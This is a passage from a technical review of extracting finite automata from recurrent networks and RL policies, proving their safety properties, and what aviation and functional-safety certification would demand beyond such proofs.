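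The test tasks were the seven Tomita languages and a version of them with decimal numbers as input. One of the decimal languages forbids three numbers in a row between −10 and 0. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test sequences and had at most four states.

The paper describes its automaton as an over-approximation, but only of the recorded runs, meaning that it accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. The paper notes that the automaton may reject other sequences that the network accepts, so a safety proof about the automaton does not carry over to the network. On the 15-symbol recordings of the leaking interlock, the box stored for the fault state would be [0.869, 1], with a tick leading back to the same state, but the algorithm does not compute where a tick takes the whole box.

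This gap looks repairable. An analyst could use the stored boxes as regions, bound the image of each one, and add any missing transitions. The proof would then depend on those bounds, and the sample would be used only to choose the regions.

### What size of network and what kind of property

| Work | Recurrent part | Length covered | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, fixed length | two layers of 32 units | 10 steps | a lander's tilt is within a limit |
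| Hosseini and colleagues, invariants | one layer of 32 units or two of 16 | unlimited | a pole stays balanced |
| Jacoby and colleagues | one or two layers of 2 to 8 units | 20 steps | small input changes do not change the speaker |
| Lin and colleagues | LSTMs with one to three layers of 32 to 128 units | 4 to 7 steps on images | small input changes do not change the label |
| Lin and Hong | 16 to 128 units | 8 to 45 steps | small input changes do not change the label |
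| Xie and Alanwar | two layers of width 64 | unlimited, for repeated text | earlier text and near-synonyms do not change the label |

Most of these results concern robustness, which covers only inputs close to a given example. An interlock needs a rule that holds over every possible run, and only the invariants of Hosseini and colleagues prove such a rule for a trained network. Their proofs cover networks with a few dozen hidden units. That is enough for a simple controller, and a designer who knows a proof will be needed can choose a network of that size from the start. It is far too small for speech or language, where even robustness proofs cover only short inputs or small models.

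### Real numbers, rounding and faulty tools

A proof in real arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates do not apply to a deployed network with 32-bit numbers. The deployed network can be less safe or safer than the real-arithmetic version. An interlock that multiplies h by exactly 1 on each tick passes the region check, since [0.5, 1] maps to itself, but the 8-bit version described earlier leaks and restarts the machine on the 89th tick. The leak of one part in a billion fails the check but disappears in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds the multiplier 0.999999999 to exactly 1.

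A verifier can account for rounding by widening each image by the largest possible rounding error before checking where it lands. The check still succeeds if the regions have enough slack. In the repaired interlock, a tick takes [0.6, 1] to [0.7, 1], which leaves room for an error of 0.1 at every step. Even 8-bit numbers with seven fractional bits cause an error of less than 0.01. When a larger network adds 64 products with 32-bit numbers, the error is at most about four millionths of the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever order the hardware adds them in. Functions such as tanh need a separate error bound. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but they had to rely on measurements of their mathematical library's accuracy.

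Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that bugs in verification tools have undermined results that were sound in theory. They propose that a tool should output a two-part proof that a separate, simpler program can check. One part proves the property for the abstraction, and the other proves that the abstraction covers the original network. Their abstractions are smaller feed-forward networks. The work is at an early stage and has not yet been evaluated.

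The same division works for an automaton built from regions. Model checking supplies the part about the automaton, and the part about coverage is a list of containments, one for each region and input. For the repaired interlock, the list has the six entries in the table above. A short program or a person working by hand can check them without trusting the tool that found the regions.

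## Deploying the extracted automaton in place of the network

Engineers need bounds on a network's hidden states only while the network runs the system. They can instead install the extracted automaton and remove the network. A proof about the automaton then applies directly to the installed controller, whether or not the transfer condition holds. Any mismatch between the automaton and the network can only affect performance.

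Extraction dropped the fault counter's overflow on the fourth fault, so the safety proof held for the two-state interlock but not for the network. If the interlock controls the machine in place of the network, the machine stays off after every fault until a clear arrives, so the extraction error removes a hazard. If extraction had instead added a forbidden transition, the model checker would have found it before anyone installed the automaton.

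The two-state automaton would also fix the leaking interlock. It stores its state as a row of a table instead of a number that shrinks, so slow drift and rounding cannot change it.

### What the argument assumes

The interlock's requirement covers only inputs and outputs, so its proof does not depend on how the plant behaves. A requirement such as "the robot never hits an obstacle" also depends on where the robot's actions take it, so proving it requires a correct model of the environment. The automaton reads symbols, so the system must translate sensor readings into symbols correctly. The automaton must also do its job well enough to be worth installing.

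The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each action taken in a state leads to a next state with known probabilities. The controller receives only an observation, which several states may share, so it may need memory to tell them apart. A finite-state controller stores this memory as its current node, one of a finite set. For each node and observation, it specifies the probability of each action and of each next node.

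Combining the controller with the POMDP gives a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state *s* and a memory node *n*. If state *s* produces observation *z*, the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ π(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a),

where η is the controller's memory update, π its choice of action and T the environment's response. A probabilistic model checker then solves equations over these pairs to find the exact chance of reaching a goal, or the expected cost, in the model.

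Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) give a small example in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. An agent must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9, but it cannot tell three states apart. A controller with one memory node that always moves up succeeds one time in three. Adding a second node lets the controller alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

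### Making the network's memory discrete

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract automata from policies, which are networks that choose actions. They record a trained policy's hidden states, then train a small second network, called a bottleneck, to compress each hidden vector into a list of values, each −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the vector from that list. They insert the bottleneck into the policy's memory loop, so everything the policy remembers passes through the discrete code. They do the same for observations with another bottleneck. If reconstruction errors hurt performance, they retrain the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.

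Zeng and colleagues trained discrete networks from scratch in 1993. Koul and colleagues could not get good results that way on Atari video games, so they started from an ordinary trained network. A bottleneck of 64 units allows 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) codes, but a policy uses only a few of them. Finally, Koul and colleagues ran the discrete network, recorded which codes followed which, and minimised the resulting Moore machine.

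With a 16-unit bottleneck, extraction gave the known minimal automaton for six of the seven Tomita grammars. The exception was grammar 6, where the network itself was only 99% accurate. With eight units, the machine extracted for grammar 5 had 115 states instead of the correct four and was 96% accurate. The Atari results for four combinations of bottleneck sizes follow.

| Game | Network's score | States before minimisation | States after | Machine's score |
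|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 |

Koul and colleagues trace the losses in the last two games to rare situations that the bottleneck reconstructs poorly. In Breakout, the player must press fire after clearing the first board, and the discrete policy never does, so the game times out.

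The automaton has no entry for situations absent from the recorded runs. Before installing it, an engineer would have to choose a default action for these situations, such as "stop", and include that default in the version that the model checker examines.

### Perfect scores without looking at the screen

The three-state Pong machine has one state per action, and the next state depends only on the current observation. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same game.

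One pruning method starts with the automaton before minimisation and looks for decision points, which are states where the observation affects what happens next. It then deletes the branches at each decision point one at a time, beginning with the least used, and sends the automaton down the most frequent branch instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the deletion is permanent.

Pruning removed every decision point from the machines for all seven deterministic Atari games tested. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The pruned Pong machine gets the maximum score by playing a fixed series of actions, without using the screen input. Before pruning, its main decision had depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, which did not affect the result.

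Both accounts of Pong can be right because the game is deterministic. When the same frames always appear in the same order, a controller can choose its next action based on either what the current frame looks like or where that frame falls in the sequence.

A model checker with a deterministic model of Pong would correctly prove that the fixed series of actions wins. But if the real ball started somewhere else, the proof would not apply, and the controller could not react. A controller that has only memorised its environment can therefore have both a high score and a valid proof, which makes the accuracy of the model even more important.

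Results varied across tasks with randomness. For CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart, the pruned machines had four states and two decision points and kept the perfect score of 500. On Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of one machine's 195 decision points. The machine still had 1,387 states, and its score fell from 180 to 172. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs used mostly separate states, so an automaton built from them would probably lack many of the states needed for a new run.

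### From sensor readings to symbols

The Atari machines replace the recurrent part of the network, but they still depend on other neural networks. A convolutional network and a bottleneck encoder turn each screen image into a symbol, which the machine then looks up in its table.

A translation error can make the system unsafe even when the proof about the automaton is correct. Suppose an interlock's translator outputs "tick" when a sensor has detected a fault. The automaton stays in OK and outputs "go". This meets its specification, because it received no fault symbol, but the machine keeps running with the fault.

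In *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) studied a recurrent controller that holds an underwater platform in place against disturbances that can exceed its thrusters' strength. The controller reads continuous positions and velocities and outputs continuous forces, so they trained discrete interfaces for its inputs and outputs. To explain the controller, they kept only the memory states it used under many different disturbance patterns. In about 70% of test runs, it cycled among some of these states, each corresponding to thrust at its limit. Lu and Liu could not analyse whether the platform was stable, which a safety case would need to establish.

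The translator that turns raw inputs into the automaton's symbols can be as simple as the rule "report a fault above 90 °C". Unlike an image encoder, such a rule can be checked by an engineer just by reading it. The case for installing an automaton is therefore much stronger when its inputs are already discrete, as they are for buttons, switches and protocol messages.

### Extract, check and retrain

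An installed controller does not have to copy the network faithfully, so engineers can change it until it passes verification. Carr and colleagues do this in a loop, in which they extract a controller with the bottleneck method, combine it with the POMDP and run a model checker. If the controller fails, the model checker identifies the pairs of environment state and memory node that are critical to the failure.

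In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) choose the remedy based on how arbitrary the controller's choices are at those pairs. They measure this by the average entropy of its action probabilities, scaled from 0 to 1 like the ambiguity score. High entropy suggests that the network has not learned what to do there, so it gets more training data starting from those states. If entropy is low, the controller gets more memory nodes. In the example with three identical-looking states, the controller that always moves up has an entropy of 0, so the method adds a second node, which solves the problem.

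The 2020 experiments compare extracted controllers with controllers that have hand-designed memory structures, and with two solvers that work directly on the POMDP. For the mazes and grids, the table gives expected cost, so lower is better. For navigation, it gives the probability of reaching a target without hitting an obstacle. The number of memory nodes is in brackets.

| Task | States | Extracted | Hand-designed memory | Better of two solvers |
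|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5) | 23 | 13.29 (3) | 14.40 (6) | 12.04 |
| Maze(10) | 38 | 23.02 (5) | 100.21 (11) | no result |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 5.91 (9) | 6.62 (4) | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 35.32 (16) | 531.05 (24) | no result |
| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 0.98 (9) | 0.96 (4) | no result |

Carr and colleagues describe the extracted controllers as within 2% of the optimum. This is roughly true for the smallest mazes and grids, but on Maze(5) and Grid(5) the costs were 10% and 9% above the better solver's. Extraction has the advantage of still working where the solvers run out of memory. The 2021 article reports results for POMDPs with up to millions of states.

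The loop may never produce an acceptable controller, because finding one that meets a given specification is undecidable in general. Any controller that passes is proven to meet the specification, but only for the POMDP. The proof also establishes only a probability of success, and the navigation controller fails about 2% of the time even if the POMDP is exactly right.

### Larger problems and uncertain models

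*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a system that trains an LSTM policy by trial and error in a simulator. Lexpop then extracts a controller in one of two ways, both of which use only the policy's recorded observations and actions.

The first, Alergia, merges histories with similar futures, as Dong and colleagues' method does. Its controllers had 4 to 20 memory nodes on the single-model tasks. The second, SIG, trains a new network to imitate the policy. The new network's memory is a probability distribution over a set of nodes, and the user chooses how many nodes there are. During training, Gumbel-softmax approximates a random jump to one node while still providing a gradient. Afterwards, SIG runs the network once for every combination of node and observation and writes the results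 into a table, so the table has no gaps, unlike one built from recorded transitions.

The main baseline was SAYNT, which searches for a controller using the POMDP itself. It had 30 minutes per task, roughly as long as Lexpop took to train the network and extract a controller. Higher values are better in every row, and the last three rows show probabilities of success.

| Task | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia | SIG |
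|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

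All the SIG controllers in this table have three memory nodes, and they perform almost as well as the networks. The networks' values come from 512 simulated runs, while a model checker computed the controllers' values. On intercept-16, the controller's verified 0.99 is slightly lower than the networks' simulated average of 1.00 but much better supported. Lexpop clearly beat SAYNT on five of the seven tasks, all but the two smallest. Even so, a verified success rate of 58% on the drone task would be unacceptable for most safety-critical purposes.

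Hudák and colleagues also address uncertainty about the environment. They take a family of POMDPs with the same observations and actions but different dynamics or rewards, and look for one controller with the best worst-case value. After each extraction, a verification tool finds the family member on which the controller does worst, and Lexpop adds that member to the training set. Picking members at random instead made training unstable on the drone task.

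On a family of 3,200 drone models with up to 44,000 states each, the worst-case probability of success averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the rival method RFPG. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RFPG, which ran so slowly on this task that Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to a single memory node. RFPG did better on two families of small models.

Extraction was harder with several models than with one. On one obstacle-avoidance task, the performance gap between the extracted controllers and the network grew as the network improved. A version of SIG with continuous memory kept pace with the network, so the gap came from restricting memory to a few nodes. The worst-case guarantee covers only the listed models, so it doesn't apply if the real environment differs from all of them.

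### Controllers proved correct for every input length

The arithmetic tasks of Papazov and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties. The environment is a grid of symbols whose rules are known exactly, and the controller reads one symbol at a time, so neither the model nor the translation can be wrong.

The main network updates its hidden vector by h′ = A[x]h, where the symbol x selects the matrix. It is trained on records from a hand-designed controller that omit the controller's internal states. For binary addition, 25 records with numbers of up to three digits were enough. A network with 4,335 parameters learned to simulate Turing machines from 75 records of five programs. Because the program is written on the grid, this network could also run five programs it had not seen in training.

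One extraction method groups nearby hidden states. The other applies to networks whose matrix columns are probability distributions. It continues training with a growing penalty of 1 − Σpᵢ² on each column, which is zero only when one entry has all the probability, and then keeps only the largest entry in each column.

| Task | States, hand-designed | States, by grouping | States, by largest entry |
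|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Turing-machine simulation | 15 | 44 | 28 |

Grouping also gave controllers with 52 states for decimal addition and 182 for decimal multiplication, which makes eight in all.

The correctness proofs divide the hand-designed algorithm into phases, such as "walk right to the plus sign" or "carry a one". Each phase has a matching set of states in the extracted controller. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, the proofs verify that the algorithm and the extracted controller write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states. The 22-state adder needs 50 such checks and the decimal multiplier needs 1,509, all of which a program can carry out.

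The other part of the proof shows that the phases cover every valid run, however long. When the controllers add A and B, the grid after k rounds holds A plus the number formed by the last k digits of B. Each round adds the next digit in the right place, so the result is correct when no digits remain. By induction, the two controllers then take identical actions on inputs of every length.

An engineer who runs the extracted controller can rely on these proofs directly. Applying them to the neural network requires one of the two assumptions sketched earlier, which are given in full below.

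- *Graph stability*, for grouping. There is a distance ε > 0 and a finite sample of valid runs such that adding any finite number of further valid runs, complete or partial, still gives a successful extraction and the same graph. Only the names of the states may change. The start state, symbols read, outputs and stopping actions must stay the same.
- *Uniformly bounded leakage*, for the largest-entry method. Let q be the extracted controller's state at a given step, and e_q the vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. There are constants ε and ρ, the same for all inputs and run lengths, such that ‖h − e_q‖₁ ≤ ε before every action and rounding changes each action score by at most ρ. These constants must satisfy ε + 2ρ < μ, where μ is the smallest lead of a correct action over its closest rival when h is exactly e_q.

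Graph stability was tested by adding runs one at a time and comparing the graphs. The graph stopped changing at run 4 of 100 for binary addition, 42 of 100 for binary multiplication, 23 of 100 for Turing-machine simulation and 143 of 250 for decimal addition. For decimal multiplication it stopped changing only at run 1,870 of 2,000, which leaves 130 runs as evidence of stability. If those runs had been random, they would limit the chance that the next one changes the graph to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. However, 1,645 of the 2,000 inputs were chosen to cover the steps of the known algorithm, which can't be done when the algorithm is unknown.

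To assess leakage, they measured how much of each column's weight fell on a single entry. In the arithmetic networks, this was at least 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for every column. That does not bound the leakage over a whole run. If each step leaked 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the weight and none returned, half would be gone after about 5.8 million steps, and the longest additions tested take 50 million. Several networks of this type completed those additions without error even before the penalty sharpened their columns, so the leaks evidently do not just add up. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the runs tested.

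### Could someone have designed the automaton directly?

If a small automaton can run the system, training a network first may be unnecessary. It was unnecessary for the arithmetic controllers, because hand-designed versions already existed. Those versions have fewer states, supplied the training records and served as the standard of correctness in the proofs. Papazov and colleagues trained the networks to show that gradient descent can find exact algorithms. The two-state interlock is also easier to write down than to extract. On small POMDPs, methods that search for a controller directly often find better ones than extraction does.

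It is much weaker for large POMDPs, where the number of memory nodes can understate the size of the controller. The SIG controller for evade-n17 has only three nodes, but the task has about 158,000 observations, so the controller's table can have up to 474,000 entries, too many for an engineer to fill in by hand. Hand-designed memory also did badly on Carr and colleagues' larger mazes and grids, where the right structure was not obvious.

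Computing a controller directly from a model of the environment is a more serious alternative to extracting one from a network. Verification already requires such a model, and anyone who has one can use it to search for a controller without training a network. Carr and colleagues note that computing a suitable controller directly is EXPTIME-complete, so even a small controller can be very hard to find. On large models, the search algorithm SAYNT relied mainly on an initial controller with no memory and could not improve on it. These comparisons depend on time limits of 30 minutes or an hour, and a better search algorithm could reverse the results. For now, they support using a recurrent network to find good candidates for large problems and a model checker to verify them.

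## What safety-critical use demands beyond a verified automaton

Regulators approve a whole system, including its sensors, software, hardware and operators. A proof about an automaton covers only one part of that system, and its value depends on how the automaton relates to the program the system runs. Civil aviation has detailed guidance on both formal proof and machine learning, so it is the clearest example of what else an engineer would have to show.

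### Targets that testing cannot reach

On a large aircraft, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean fewer than one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). IEC 61508 (2010), the general standard for safety-related electronics, sets a target between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the most critical functions in continuous use.

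Suppose a system fails at a constant rate λ. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−λt), so showing that λ is below 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence takes

t = ln(20)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

without a failure. That is about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies side by side would shorten it to 342 years, but any change to the software would restart the clock. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, and found that these models need excessive testing too.

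Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case in 1993 using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an engineer begins with no opinion about λ and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. Anyone who claims a higher chance needs strong evidence from outside the test. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability one can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

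According to Butler's NASA page on formal methods, developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods, because nobody can measure reliability at the 10⁻⁹ level. This is a good reason to want a proof, but a proof shows only that a property holds if certain assumptions are true. It doesn't give a failure rate for those assumptions. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that an extracted automaton lacks a dangerous transition that the network has, model checking the automaton does not reduce that chance.

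### From errors per sequence to failures per hour

A PAC guarantee limits the probability of an error on one random sequence, whereas a safety target limits failures per hour of operation. Converting one into the other requires information about the system that the guarantee does not provide.

The hourly error rate depends partly on how many sequences the system processes per hour. If a system reads one symbol per second and resets every ten symbols, it processes 360 sequences per hour. An error probability of 10⁻⁹ per sequence then allows up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, which is 360 times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. If the system never resets, a ten-hour flight is a single sequence of 36,000 symbols, and a guarantee for ten-symbol sequences does not cover it.

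The conversion also depends on how often dangerous situations arise. The leaking interlock, which restarts the machine on the 69th tick after a fault, makes no errors on sequences of up to 15 symbols. But in a plant with one fault per 1,000 hours, where operators leave half of the faults uncleared for more than 69 seconds, it fails about once every 2,000 hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The rate of dangerous failures can also be lower than the error rate suggests, because some errors, such as an unnecessary "stop", may be harmless.

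In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects performance measurements to give a conservative estimate of how likely each type of failure is. But it cautions that errors estimated from data are averages, and that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis needs further research. It suggests choosing an error measure that reflects the hazard, adding a margin for unseen data, and then studying the operating conditions where errors are concentrated. The last step matters for recurrent networks because a small average error can come from one input pattern that always fails.

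EASA also asks for a limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. One of the formulas it gives is

gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N),

where N is the number of training examples, δ the probability that the limit is wrong, and d the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. With d = 5,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 17 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead. This leads back to a sampling guarantee, with the same dependence on the distribution of inputs.

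### When a proof counts as evidence

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. It assigns no failure rate to software, and instead demands more evidence where a failure would have worse consequences. Its supplement DO-333 explains when formal methods can provide some of that evidence. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the supplement in 2010, while their committee was still drafting it. An applicant has to meet four conditions:

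- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The applicant describes and justifies every assumption.
- The formal requirement is a conservative version of the original one in ordinary language.

A proof about a model can therefore count as evidence. An automaton is a formal model, and Brown and colleagues list model checking as one of three kinds of analysis, along with theorem proving and abstract interpretation. The conditions are easy to meet for a claim about the automaton alone.

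A claim about the network is harder to support because extraction becomes part of the verification method. In the fault counter example, k-means and majority voting led to a "proof" of a property that the network violates, so that combination is not sound. Bounding where each region of hidden states can go is a form of abstract interpretation and can be sound. In 2005, Taylor and Darrah proposed rule extraction as a formal method for verifying neural networks. Under the conditions above, that description fits only extraction methods that cover everything the network can do.

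The applicant must also connect the model to the running code. If the proof concerns source code, DO-333 requires evidence that the compiled program keeps the proved property. Military Embedded Systems describes a process for meeting this requirement in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. Its developers have discussed the process with EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. A network verified through its automaton needs two connections, one from the automaton to the trained network and another from the trained network to the compiled program.

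Testing is mandatory no matter what the applicant proves. According to Brown and colleagues, formal analysis can replace tests for some properties, such as the longest possible running time, but tests remain the primary way to verify the compiled program. They also note that a finite set of tests cannot in general verify a requirement containing "always" or "never". The interlock's rule is such a requirement, so it needs both the proof and the tests.

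A proof can also leave gaps that testing would have revealed. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and unexercised code may point to a missing requirement. A proof covers every case of the requirement it addresses but does not reveal that another requirement is missing. The guidance therefore calls for the applicant to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, that outputs depend only on the inputs they should, and that no unexplained code remains. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation standards, explained in 2020 that proofs about compiled code leave the objectives for that code unchanged but add one about the adequacy of the verification.

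Installing the automaton in place of the network makes most of this much easier. The program is then a table and a few lines of lookup code. Engineers can test all six entries of the two-state interlock on the real hardware. The largest controller table in the previous section, with up to 474,000 entries, would take about eight minutes to check at 1,000 entries per second.

These routes are more demanding in practice than on paper. NASA expected even companies working with conventional software to need guidance beyond the DO-333 supplement, so in 2012 it awarded Boeing and Rockwell Collins the study that produced *DO-333 case studies*.

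### Machine-learning guidance in late 2026

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace code back to requirements, but nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight in a neural network. In a joint report, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE found existing aviation standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

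Their replacement, ED-324 (also called ARP6983), is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, is due in June 2027. This delay affects the controllers that Carr and colleagues and Hudák and colleagues extract, because many of the networks behind such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning.

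EASA's work has moved faster, but it is not finished either:

| Document | Status | Relevance to extracted automata |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | published March 2024 | covers mainly networks trained on labelled data |
| Proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | published November 2025 | set general requirements for trustworthy AI |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | comments closed August 2026 | adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

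Under Issue 02, EASA initially accepts machine learning only where the learned component is below the two highest assurance levels, A and B, citing limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for the hardest objectives. It also rejects systems that keep learning in operation. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but notes that current research seems "limited to local evaluations". That description fits most proofs about recurrent networks, though not the invariants that Hosseini and colleagues proved for whole runs.

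The proposed rules appear to keep a similar limit. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation website, NPA 2025-07 excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

Until the rules are final, authorities can decide case by case. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that aviation still has no certification process for AI-based systems. But EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, extra requirements for design features that the ordinary rules do not cover.

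An automaton installed as a lookup table may avoid some of these restrictions. EASA's 2024 paper treats a component as machine learning if it contains a learned model, and a lookup table contains none. One can reasonably argue for treating the table as ordinary software, because engineers can verify it without knowing how it was produced. But no ruling settles the question. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog summary of Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, which draws its own inferences from stored knowledge, from traditional programs with handwritten, traceable rules. An extracted table fits neither description well. If a neural network still turns camera images into the automaton's symbols, that network is a learned component however the table is classified.

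The extraction software may also need to be qualified. In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, EASA proposed qualifying the tool in proportion to the risk. By that standard, an engineer could use any clustering method to suggest regions, provided that a separate program then checks every containment. Without that check, the clustering software itself would need to be qualified, and it is hard to see how k-means could be.

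Road vehicles and industrial equipment have their own standards. ISO 26262 (2018) covers electronic systems in road vehicles and recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four integrity levels. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in vehicles. IEC 61508 includes formal proof among its verification techniques, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how AI fits with functional safety. A proof can also contribute evidence in these industries, but a proof about an extracted automaton has the same difficulty as in aviation.

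### Checks for each premise

The five-premise argument fails if any premise that the proof relies on is false. Each check below tests for one way this could happen.

| Check | Premise it protects | Example of a fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Replay each counterexample on the network | 2: clusters match automaton states | a false alarm from a mixed cluster |
| Bound where every region can go | 3: no transitions are missing | a leak of any size |
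| Run long and rare sequences | 1 and 3: the clusters and transitions are complete | an overflow on the fourth fault |
| Validate the step from sensor to symbol | 4: the specification expresses the real requirement | a fault that arrives as "tick" |
| Verify the deployed arithmetic and hardware | 5: the deployed system is the one examined | a multiplier rounded below 1 |
| Repeat the analysis after retraining | 5 | a new weight that reopens an old leak |

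Long sequences are worth designing by hand because random sampling rarely produces them. One simple plan is to bring the network to each state of the automaton and then hold each input for as long as the system might run between resets. The interlock has two states and three inputs, so this takes six runs. If each run lasts 24 hours at one symbol per second, the test detects any leak larger than about eight parts per million per tick. Detecting much smaller leaks still requires the region check.

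For rare combinations, EASA asks for tests that cover all pairs of operating parameters, such as each type of weather with each time of day. A recurrent network can also fail because of the order or number of its inputs, even under normal operating conditions. The fault counter needs four faults without a clear, so its test plan should include repeated events as well as pairs of conditions.

The translation from sensor readings to symbols can easily be the largest source of risk. Suppose a plant has one fault per 1,000 hours, and the translator misses one fault in 10,000. Real faults then go unreported to the automaton about 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is 100 times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹, even if everything else is perfect. Reaching the target would require a miss rate of one in a million, and showing that by sampling at 95% confidence would take about three million independent, realistic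 faults without a miss. A translator that only applies a fixed threshold needs no such sampling, though the sensor can still fail.

**Arithmetic and hardware.** EASA asks applicants to verify that converting a trained model for its final hardware has not changed its required properties. It lists fixed-point number formats and mathematical libraries among the possible differences, and warns that graphics processors can behave in ways that existing guidance does not cover. One method it suggests is running the same test data on both versions and comparing the results. This would not be enough for the interlock whose multiplier becomes 127/128 in 8-bit arithmetic, because both versions give identical outputs on short sequences. Formal methods, which EASA also mentions for this step, are clearly the better choice here.

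**Retraining.** The old proof does not apply to a retrained network, but the engineer may not have to start from nothing. If the proof used regions, a program can check the same regions against the new weights. The repaired interlock requires six containment checks and a check of the outputs. If they all succeed, the old automaton is still valid. If one fails, the engineer needs new regions or a new extraction. The same applies when an unchanged network is moved to a new site, because the sensors, inputs and typical delays may differ. EASA asks for an impact assessment before anyone reuses a trained model in this way.

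### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor watches the system while it operates and intervenes when something goes wrong. For the interlock, the monitor needs only one bit of memory, which turns on at a fault symbol and off at a clear symbol. If the network outputs "go" while the bit is on, the monitor replaces it with "stop". This enforces the safety property whatever the network outputs, as long as the monitor receives the right symbols and controls the machine's power.

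The monitor here is again the two-state interlock, which comes from the specification rather than the network. If an analyst had faithfully extracted the four-state fault counter from the network and used it as the monitor, it would overflow on the same fourth fault as the network, and both would output "go". An extracted automaton is useful for detecting departures from a network's usual behaviour, but it cannot be relied on to detect errors in that behaviour.

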